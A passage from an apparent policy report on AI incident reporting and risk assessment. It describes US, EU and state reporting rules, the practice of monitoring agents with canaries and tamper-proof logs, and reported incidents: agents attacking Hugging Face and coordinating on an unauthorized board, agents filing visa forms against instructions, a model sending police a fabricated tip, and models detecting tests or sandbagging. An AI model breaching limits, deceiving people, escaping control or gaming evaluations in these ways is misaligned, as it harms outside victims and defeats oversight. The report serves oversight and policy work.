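The word "significant" leaves companies a lot of discretion. The practices advise each company to set its own criteria for scoring severity, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies could score the same event differently, so an agency should ask for both the score and a description of what the agent did.

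The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, a company restricts what its agents can reach, runs drills and gives outsiders a way to report problems. To detect incidents, it monitors the network and the agents' reasoning and outputs, and keeps logs where the agents cannot alter them. It also plants "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes outside its limits. According to The National Law Review, the response includes shutting down the agents involved, pausing similar ones and preserving enough evidence to reconstruct what happened. Before restarting, the company should check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

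Companies should report to affected parties, the government and the public throughout an incident. Under practice 9, on notifying government, a company first meets its legal duties, including any duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA. It then voluntarily reports control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because reporting only that a system was compromised would not explain the agent's behaviour. Someone at CAISSI or the NSA would still have to pass a report to biological or nuclear specialists if, for example, an agent had entered a pathogen laboratory's network.

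The practices give less help to the organizations that agents break into. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that the practices are mainly for organizations that train or test agents, and none of the known victims was doing either when it was hit. Practice 8 does ask developers to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with them. But a victim that notices an intrusion before the developer does needs to know whom to contact, and a list of every developer's reporting channel would help.

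### Attempted misuse needs another route

The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary directed. If someone gets past a model's safeguards and uses it to help with a pathogen, that is not a control incident, because the model did what the person asked. The same applies if an attacker hides instructions in a web page that an agent reads. A company could therefore report every control incident and still not tell the government that a customer had tried to make a biological or nuclear weapon.

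The agencies had a good reason for the exclusion. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a jailbreak and an agent crossing a boundary on its own are very different events, though they can produce similar headlines. Counting them together would make it harder to see whether agents were becoming less controllable, so misuse needs a separate form and recipient. NIST may eventually supply part of this, because it is considering adding a part on misuse and malfunction to its main incident guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

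Under US guidance, DNA synthesis firms should contact the FBI's weapons of mass destruction coordinators about suspicious orders. AI companies could use the same contacts for both biological and nuclear cases, and the FBI could bring in health officials or the National Nuclear Security Administration. Companies should report an attempt once a specialist has confirmed that it is serious, since most automatic flags concern harmless users.

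Companies also share information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about ways around safeguards, threats such as attempted misuse, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This can help them detect a person who splits suspicious questions among several companies, at least if all of them are members. But sharing among companies does not by itself inform the government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides for the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. A monitor needs both, and should ask the forum at least for the number and type of warnings its members exchange.

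### Reporting duties in Europe, California and New York

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
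| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
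| US practices of October 2026 | Control incident or near miss | None that binds | CAISSI and the NSA | None |

The deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's involvement, not when the incident happens. The EU code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

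California's law has the narrowest reporting triggers. A critical safety incident is any of the following: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control over a model that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the deception trigger can apply before harm occurs, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

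Neither state law would therefore produce many reports of near misses or attempted misuse. If someone spent weeks getting a model's help with a pathogen and then gave up, the developer would probably not have to report it under either law. California's law has two features worth copying. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the reports are exempt from public records requests, so a company's competitors can't obtain them that way.

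### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented control incident so far. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, Fortune's coverage, and *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability | 0–2 |
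| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | 46 |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack first. Its AI-assisted defences stopped the agents, and the company announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out whose agents they were. OpenAI then disclosed this publicly within a day.

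If the clock started with OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, a 24-hour rule like the one in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* would have required a report by 21 July. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the EU code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach on 25 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI's public statement came within all four deadlines, but it was not a formal report.

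It is less clear whether any of the three laws applied. New York's was not yet in force. Nobody was injured and no known loss came near $1 billion, so California's would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI has signed the EU code, which sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but experts doubt that the AI Act applies to a model still in testing. The Commission also could not impose fines until 2 August. The October practices would clearly have covered the attack, but they are not binding and the agencies published them three months after it.

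Shorter deadlines would not have reduced the nine-day delay before OpenAI's discovery. It would be better to send technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses it came from, to every major developer as soon as a victim finds them. Each developer would then have a day to search its own logs. If OpenAI had received Hugging Face's traces on 16 July, it might have identified its agents by the 17th.

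The reports of 26 August show why officials need further reports after a first notice. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Officials could not have learned from the first announcement alone that so many agents had coordinated.

### The visa applications

In October Anthropic disclosed a set of incidents that were less serious but took much longer to detect. Its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. All were incomplete, so officials processed none of them, and the department said nobody had hacked its systems. Hoefer explains that a model had been told to fill in a practice copy of a form. When it could not load the copy, it found and submitted the real form. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s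 White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report gave this explanation but did not name the agency that received the form, so the link to the visa applications is probable but unconfirmed.

Anthropic found most of its cases in a transcript review that it began in July. It started with cyber evaluations, in which agents should have had no internet access, and later searched a much wider range of tests, including some that allowed access. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic told the White House it had discovered the new incidents in late September. The State Department heard on 8 October, at least 38 days after the last application and at least 130 days after the first.

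The same disclosure gives more exact dates for another case. On 18 July a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. Nine days would meet California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one, though neither law would have required a report, since nobody was hurt and no model weights were stolen. The EU's definition of a serious incident would also be hard to meet.

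Hoefer thinks the visa case looks much like a control incident under the October practices. Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026) reports that one agent sent a federal form despite instructions not to, which would breach an explicit limit. Under the practices, Anthropic would have told the agencies involved and could have sent CAISSI an explanation. Anthropic did notify every agency and published a report, but did not say how many incidents it had found. Outsiders cannot calculate how often its agents misbehave without that number and the number of transcripts it searched.

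On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. The statement also does not define an incident or make clear whether "immediately" means hours or days. A company that wanted to comply could not be sure whether it had to report a misdirected form as well as an attack on a power grid.

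### The federal protocol and the sharing law

The task force has since started working out the details. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents to federal officials. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. On 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for developers' reports, and members discussed how to get banks, power companies and other critical services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported. The protocol could cover more than the October practices, since the task force is also looking at jailbreaks and hacks by people. As of early December the task force had not published the protocol.

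The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. It also restricts regulators from using that information in enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. The law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions, the latest of which ends on 11 December 2026.

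A ten-year extension of the cyber information-sharing law has support in both parties. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the annual defence bill, as the House passed it, would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants the law to ban government pressure over social media posts, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

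The defence bill and a temporary funding bill could each include an extension. On 30 November, Congress still had no agreed plan to fund the government, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Three days later, Senate leader John Thune started the procedure for a package that might include both bills, but he had not released its text (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

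Even if Congress renews the law, it will cover only part of the information a monitor needs. A developer could probably share details of the flaw an agent exploited and the traces it left. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would like to add items such as distillation attacks, in which someone questions a model repeatedly to train a copy. Requests for help with a pathogen are not signs of a cyber threat, so companies that share them would need separate protection.

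### Whether reporting should be compulsory

Voluntary reporting has been slow. CNA reports that companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. TechRadar's writer counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, but by his own tally the total is likely above 80. He sells security services, so he has an interest in a high figure. Without compulsory reports, though, an agency has little evidence to correct him.

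The main argument against requiring companies to report incidents is that they will hide what could hurt them. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. As Hoefer observes, this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to an engineer trying to prevent the next incident. Timothy Laseter, a business professor quoted by Buie-Moltz, thinks the worst outcome would be companies concealing flaws because reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown.

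It is hard to tell how much this fear affects behaviour. Daniel has seen little change in cyber information sharing since the 2015 law's long-term authority ended, although he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from joining. This is only weak evidence that legal protection matters less than companies claim, because the short extensions kept the law in force most of the time.

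Chris Parker, another professor quoted by Buie-Moltz, compares AI incidents with product recalls, where a company may discover a defect that customers and regulators cannot see. But compulsory reporting can give a company a reason to avoid concluding that it has found a defect, if the deadline starts from that conclusion. US carmakers, for example, must tell the regulator within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. Staff at General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch for years before the company recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

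To encourage candour, the United States lets pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before passing the information on. A pilot who reports within ten days generally avoids a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar scheme could suit near misses at AI companies, because the government needs many honest reports of them more than it needs to punish anyone.

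Developers should have to report when an AI agent has affected an outside system or a specialist has confirmed a serious attempt at misuse, because other people may need to act at once. They could send a few lines within 24 hours and a full account later. The law could stop courts from treating the first notice as an admission of fault, while keeping the company liable for the harm and for hiding it. Several bills in Congress include parts of this system. The FRONTIER Act would require advanced AI developers to report incidents, and a Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed investigations board whose findings could not make anyone liable.

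A reporting duty also has to keep companies looking for incidents. The number of reports an agency receives is

reports = incidents × share detected × share reported

Suppose 100 incidents occur, and a company detects 60 of them and voluntarily reports half of those. The agency gets 30 reports. If a new law requires the company to report incidents, it may report 90% of those it detects. But if fear of liability also leads it to search less and detect only 30, the agency gets 27 reports. The law should therefore also require companies to keep logs and search them regularly, as Anthropic did with its transcripts.

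Outside auditors could estimate how many incidents the searches miss, using the same method as for undiscovered software flaws. If a company finds 20 incidents in a set of transcripts, an auditor finds 15 in the same set, and 10 incidents appear in both searches, the likely total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the two searches found 25, so about five remain undiscovered, and the company missed about a third of the total. As with software flaws, the two searches should use different tools, and the auditor should also read some transcripts that no program has flagged.

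## Combining the indicators into one assessment

By this stage a monitoring office has test scores, trial results, counts of attempted misuse, incident reports and forecasts, all in different units. A minister wants to know how likely serious harm has become, how bad it could be, and whether to act. The office can answer these questions in five steps. It checks that each indicator is sound, converts each one into a judgement of likelihood and harm, combines the judgements, states its confidence in the result, and compares that result with thresholds it tied to actions in advance.

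### Checking that a test result is sound

A test *saturates* when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer measure improvement. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network saturated in its first use in 2026, when both Astra models succeeded in every attempt. The newer model needed much less time and money, but the success rate doesn't show this improvement. An assessor should treat a saturated score as a minimum estimate of a model's ability and compare models on cost or speed instead.

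Scores also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools, stores its notes and controls when it stops. Epoch AI found in 2025 that changing the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's result on a test of repairing real software by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A gap of that size between two models' scores could therefore come from the scaffolds the evaluators used. Attackers can also build a better scaffold than the evaluators did.

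Some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. A model that recognizes a test can look safer than it is by behaving better, or less capable than it is by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

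Safeguards can completely change a test result. In 2026, SecureBio found that one variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused very few requests for help evading DNA screening, which is closer to what someone who had stolen the model would experience. A later variant refused all of them, which is closer to what an ordinary customer would experience.

An office can catch most of these problems by recording a score only if it comes with the model version, the scaffold, the spending limit, the state of the safeguards and the number of attempts. It is harder to tell when a model has recognized that it is being tested. The best check is to compare its behavior in the test with logs of its behavior with real users, but only the developer has those logs.

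### Turning a result into a likelihood and a harm

A higher capability score can mean more risk in one domain and less in another. Chin distinguishes between risks that arise when a model succeeds at something people do not want and risks that arise when it fails at something they do want. Help with a pathogen or a cyberattack is the first kind, so a more capable model makes it worse. Misreading a missile warning is the second kind, and a more capable model might do it less often. An office that used one capability score for all three domains could report that nuclear risk had risen when it had fallen.

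Chin also distinguishes linear risks, where one step leads to the next, from non-linear ones, where parts of a system interact. Assessors can estimate the chance that an attack by a lone group gets past each stage. This method works poorly for a nuclear crisis because each side reacts to the other, so assessors would do better to run exercises to see which combinations of events lead to escalation.

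The results then need a common scale. Britain has one in its classified National Security Risk Assessment, whose public version is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, a department or other government body owns each risk and assesses its likelihood and impact. The owner describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) defines as a worst plausible version of the hazard after discounting extreme or implausible variations. Using the same kind of scenario for every risk avoids comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another, according to an official document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

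According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, the owner estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period and scores its impact in seven categories. Local planners use the same approach. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) has five likelihood bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%.

Wide bands suit AI risk because nobody can estimate it to the nearest percentage point. The experts forecast a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic each year, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. Over five years, those chances come to about 1.5% and 7.3%, which would move the risk up one band. But a rise from 1.1% to 4.9% would not change the band, so the office should keep the underlying estimate as well.

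The British method has two weaknesses for this purpose. One is that AI mostly changes the likelihood of scenarios already on the list. In a February 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a "chronic risk", and that the science department kept a separate AI risk register. The new register of July 2026 added seven risks, including several cyber threats, according to Defence Online (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes one of these, an attack on a water company that could take months to recover from. The owner of that scenario could estimate its likelihood twice, once with current AI models and once as if attackers had none. The difference would be AI's contribution, and the office could add up these differences across the register.

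The other weakness is reliance on a single scenario for each risk. In its first report, in July 2024, the Covid inquiry criticized the government for planning mainly for an influenza pandemic. An office assessing AI should therefore use at least two scenarios for each risk, such as a lone attacker and a state programme.

### How RAND compared AI with volcanoes and nuclear war

An American precedent gives more weight to the quality of the evidence. A 2022 law required the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND researched for them, compares six hazards by their worst consequences, their likelihood and the evidence behind each judgement.

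| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur; incomplete geological record |
| Asteroid or comet causing global devastation | About once in 10 million years | Geological record, observations of nearby objects |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Robust for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
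| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data, little rigorous modelling |

The evidence column shows that AI has no number because researchers know so little about its risks. Without that column, a minister who saw a small number for volcanoes and none for AI might make the common mistake of concluding that AI was the lesser concern. Willis and colleagues recommend making plans where the evidence is adequate, funding research to reduce the uncertainty, and adapting plans to uncertainty that nobody can remove.

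The table would be a poor basis for a total, however, because adding up its rows would count an AI-assisted pandemic twice. Willis and colleagues list AI as a separate hazard and say that its effects include making nuclear war and pandemics worse. The American schedule is also far too slow for AI, since the law requires a new report only every ten years, according to PolicyRisk's *§823 Report required*. Britain switched in 2025 to updating individual risks as often as necessary, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). That is a better approach for an office that may have to reassess a risk on the day a developer releases a model.

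### Measuring the country as well as the model

The same AI model is more dangerous to a country with weak defences. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure those defences. It sorts indicators into *vulnerability*, the background conditions that make harm more likely; *coping capacity*, the means of responding immediately after harm occurs; and *adaptive capacity*, the policies that reduce the risk over the longer term. The framework covers cyber, chemical and biological attacks but not nuclear risk.

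They tried it on Australia using public data.

| | Chemical and biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against a rich-country average of 4.6 | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff had experienced attacks, against an average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Top marks for real-time disease surveillance, but only two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had trained for chemical or biological incidents in the past year | A national response centre that works around the clock |
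| Adaptive capacity | No requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale | Top tier in a global cybersecurity index, but only 15% of government bodies met the required practices |

The mixed results are more useful than a ranking. Australia's place in the top tier of the cyber index would reassure a minister, but the 15% figure shows where to spend money. Gandhi and colleagues identified medical stockpiles, DNA screening and government cybersecurity as areas for improvement. They did not calculate a total score, and they had no baseline for judging whether Australia's defences were good enough.

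Their table also shows how easily weak evidence can get into an assessment. A perfect score for communicating risk to the public appears under both coping and adaptive capacity, so a total would have counted it twice. They measure the supply of cybersecurity staff by the number of software developers on GitHub, most of whom do other work. One entry is the B− that Claude gave Australia's emergency plans when grading them against a NATO standard. An office could use such entries to decide what to check further, but they should not change an estimate.

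The framework would work best for tracking one country over time. If the share of government bodies meeting the cyber requirements rose from 15% to 60%, the office could lower its estimate of harm from an AI model even if the model had not changed.

### Combining evidence without counting it twice

In this invented example, an office wants to know whether a new model can break into an ordinary hospital network undetected. Based on its experience with earlier models, it starts with a probability of 5%. A cyber agency reports that the model passed a realistic test. The office's experts think a model with this ability would pass 80% of the time, and a model without it 20%. A biosecurity agency then reports that the model got into a copy of a laboratory's computer system. The experts would expect this 60% of the time from a model with the ability, and 20% from one without it.

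The strength of each signal is the ratio of the two percentages, which is 4 for the first report and 3 for the second. To combine them, the office turns its starting probability into odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If the reports are independent,

new odds = (1/19) × 4 × 3 = 12/19

and the probability is 12/(12 + 19), or about 39%.

Suppose the office then learns that the biosecurity agency ran no test of its own and only reworded the cyber agency's result. The second report adds no evidence, so the odds are 4/19 and the probability is about 17%. If the biosecurity agency did run its own test but used the same scaffold, the probability is between 17% and the figure for two independent tests. With a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, for instance, it is 24%.

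The mistake grows with each additional agency that reports the same test. If three agencies all relied on the first test and the office treated each report as new evidence, it would multiply the odds by 4 three times and arrive at 77%. The agencies would appear to agree, but all three reports would be based on a single test.

The starting probability matters just as much.

| Starting probability | Two independent signals | Second signal repeats the first |
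|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 4% |
| 5% | 39% | 17% |
| 20% | 75% | 50% |

Two honest officials could see the same test results and reach probabilities of 11% and 75%, so the office should publish its starting probability and the strength it gave each signal. It should also include reassuring evidence, which lowers the odds, though sometimes only slightly. For example, ten years without an epidemic would multiply the odds of the higher epidemic rate by only about 0.9.

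Intelligence agencies have made this mistake, with serious consequences. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the agencies had relied heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. Other sources had seemed to support him, which made the claim look better founded than it was.

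AI assessments can have the same problem because a few organizations produce much of the evidence. A developer, a safety institute and a panel of forecasters may all draw on SecureBio's virology test. The office should record which test or data each item rests on, who ran the test or collected the data, and who paid for it. It can then ask each agency what the agency would have reported if the original test had given the opposite result. An agency that would have changed its report is passing on evidence the office already has.

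### What practitioners' opinions can add

Where test results are scarce, an office may consult experienced people. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

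On cyber risk, 57% of respondents expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, although 81% thought it very likely to improve every kind of defence. On biological and chemical weapons, 52% thought AI favoured attackers, and 70% said it already meaningfully raised the risk of bioweapons development or would within two to three years. Half were concerned about integrating AI into nuclear command systems (NC3), while 21% were positive. The nuclear risks respondents chose most often were faulty AI-assisted warnings and people trusting the machine too much under time pressure, each chosen by 62%. These percentages come from different questions, so they cannot be used to rank the three domains.

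The survey also asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%. The online summary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, instead reports that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. The two statements are not equivalent. If a third of people are certain of something and the rest think it impossible, 33% expect it but the median probability is zero. The full report is therefore the better guide, and an office that copied the summary into its assessment would have misreported the evidence.

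An opinion survey can supply a starting probability when nothing better exists, though it cannot show what a particular model can do. It can also show where experts disagree, and therefore where a new test would be worth funding. Surveys can also measure how much risk people are willing to accept, which model tests cannot. Among respondents who gave both their estimate of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and the level of risk they found acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

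The survey's answers may not represent officials in general, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sought out people with relevant experience. They finished collecting answers on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, and a later survey might have found more worry. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the epidemic forecasts. The Future of Life Institute supported both the survey and the think-tank report *Converging Risks*. None of this makes the answers wrong, but an office should not treat the survey as wholly independent of those sources.

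### Stating confidence

Probability and confidence are different. A 17% estimate based on a single doubtful test calls for a different decision from one based on ten good tests, because it may be worth waiting a week for better evidence. American intelligence rules require analysts to distinguish probability from confidence and to state them in separate sentences, so that readers don't confuse them.

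Words that express probability also need numerical definitions. British intelligence assessments use a fixed scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. Without such a scale, one minister could read the phrase as 60% and another as 95%.

An office could define confidence by how far one plausible new result would move the estimate. If a single further test could move it from 17% to 40%, confidence is low. Confidence will usually be low on nuclear risk because governments publish so little. The office should state in its written assessment that low confidence does not mean low risk, and name the evidence that would most increase confidence.

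### Thresholds tied to safeguards and actions

An assessment is more likely to lead to action if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to it. Risk managers do this with pairs of indicators. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a *key control indicator* is one for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator passes a set threshold, the control indicator must meet a threshold of its own. For example, a developer might promise that if 25% of novices succeed in a laboratory trial with its model's help, fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the model's biological safeguards will succeed. If the developer could not achieve this, it would stop development or withhold the model.

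In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such pairs in the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. The research came from SaferAI, the nonprofit that tried to model cyber losses. The researchers scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

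Vague wording was a large part of the problem. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. None defined acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. xAI came closer than most by naming more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it did not set a probability threshold for such an event. Ten of the 12 did little or nothing to track changes outside their models, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

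Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. They judged what companies wrote, so a company with good practices but a document with little detail would score badly. SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its score is out of date. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have been much more precise without inventing anything.

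Governments therefore cannot simply adopt the developers' thresholds. An office needs its own, each with a value, an action, a named official and a deadline. Economics offers a starting point for the value. If an action costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when

probability > C / L

In the invented hospital example, suppose an attack would cost £200 million. Disconnecting the hospitals' most sensitive systems would prevent that loss but cost £50 million, so it is worth doing only if the probability of an attack is above 25%. The office would disconnect them at 39% but not at 17%, so counting the same test twice would lead to the wrong decision. An urgent patching campaign that was equally effective but cost £10 million would have a threshold of 5%, so the office should go ahead with it at either probability.

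In practice, actions rarely prevent the whole loss, and it is much harder to put a price on mass death than on a hospital outage. The rule is still useful because it shows that one estimate can support different thresholds for different actions. Cheap, reversible measures, such as warning hospitals or asking a developer for its logs, should start early, while restrictions on a model's release need stronger evidence.

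### An index, a dashboard or a written estimate

An office can present the result in three main ways.

| Format | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Single index | Easy to follow over time | The choice of weights can decide the answer |
| Dashboard of indicators | Shows what has changed | Readers have to combine the evidence themselves |
| Written estimate with dissents | Explains the reasoning and the disagreements | Slow to produce; careful wording can hide a weak judgement |

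A single index can hide large differences between the indicators it combines. In the company ratings, Microsoft's overall score of 18%, exactly the median, combined 7% for identifying risks with 28% for treating them. Different criteria can also reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. An index of biological, cyber and nuclear risk would be worse, because its makers would have to decide how many data breaches equal a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear launch. A large improvement in patching could then offset a worsening nuclear crisis in the overall score.

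A dashboard avoids those trade-offs and suits specialists who check it every week. But several indicators can turn red for the same reason, so a minister who sees five red lights may think there are five problems when one new test has changed them all.

A written estimate can explain that the five changes have one cause, and it can also record disagreement. The American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons noted that the State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept the case for a revived nuclear programme, and that the Energy Department's experts thought some imported aluminium tubes were unsuited to enriching uranium. Both were right, but the public version mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes, and did not name the agencies. Readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own experts on enrichment.

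The written estimate is the best main product for all three domains, with the dashboard as an annex and no overall index. The biological, cyber and nuclear specialists would each write a short judgement with a probability, a level of confidence and the evidence behind it. A joint section would cover only what crosses domains, such as a jailbreak that works on both pathogen and hacking requests. Any agency that disagreed would give its own probability and name the evidence that would change its judgement. If one agency says 5% and another says 60%, the office should print both figures, because neither agency believes the average.

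Written estimates take time, so the office should also issue a one-page update whenever a result crosses a threshold. Every probability should come with a date by which events or a further test could settle the question. After a few years, the office could check whether the things it called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time, and whether the dissenters forecast more accurately. It will be able to do this soonest for cyber risk, where events are frequent. For biological and nuclear risk, it can score its forecasts of test and trial results, which arrive every few months.

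## Sharing assessments and warnings across agencies and borders

An office that has written a joint assessment must then decide who may see it and how much of the evidence to send with it. A government might publish its test methods but refuse to give foreign testers access to the model. The table lists five kinds of information, roughly from least to most sensitive.

| What is shared | What it could give away | Who would probably agree to exchange it |
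|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Questions a developer could train on; in biology, hints about dangerous work | Most governments, including rivals, if the methods are general |
| Scores | Which models are most worth stealing or misusing | Allied institutes, and the public in summary |
| Alerts | The existence of a weakness | Allies; rivals too, if an incident could look like an attack |
| Incident details | Victims' networks, a developer's failures, the agents' techniques | Close allies and the victims |
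| Access to models | Every ability the model has, and the company's most valuable property | A few allied testers, with the developer's consent |

Agencies can share alerts more widely than incident details because alerts can be very short. A hospital, for example, can disconnect a system without knowing how the attack on it works.

### What stops officials from pooling evidence

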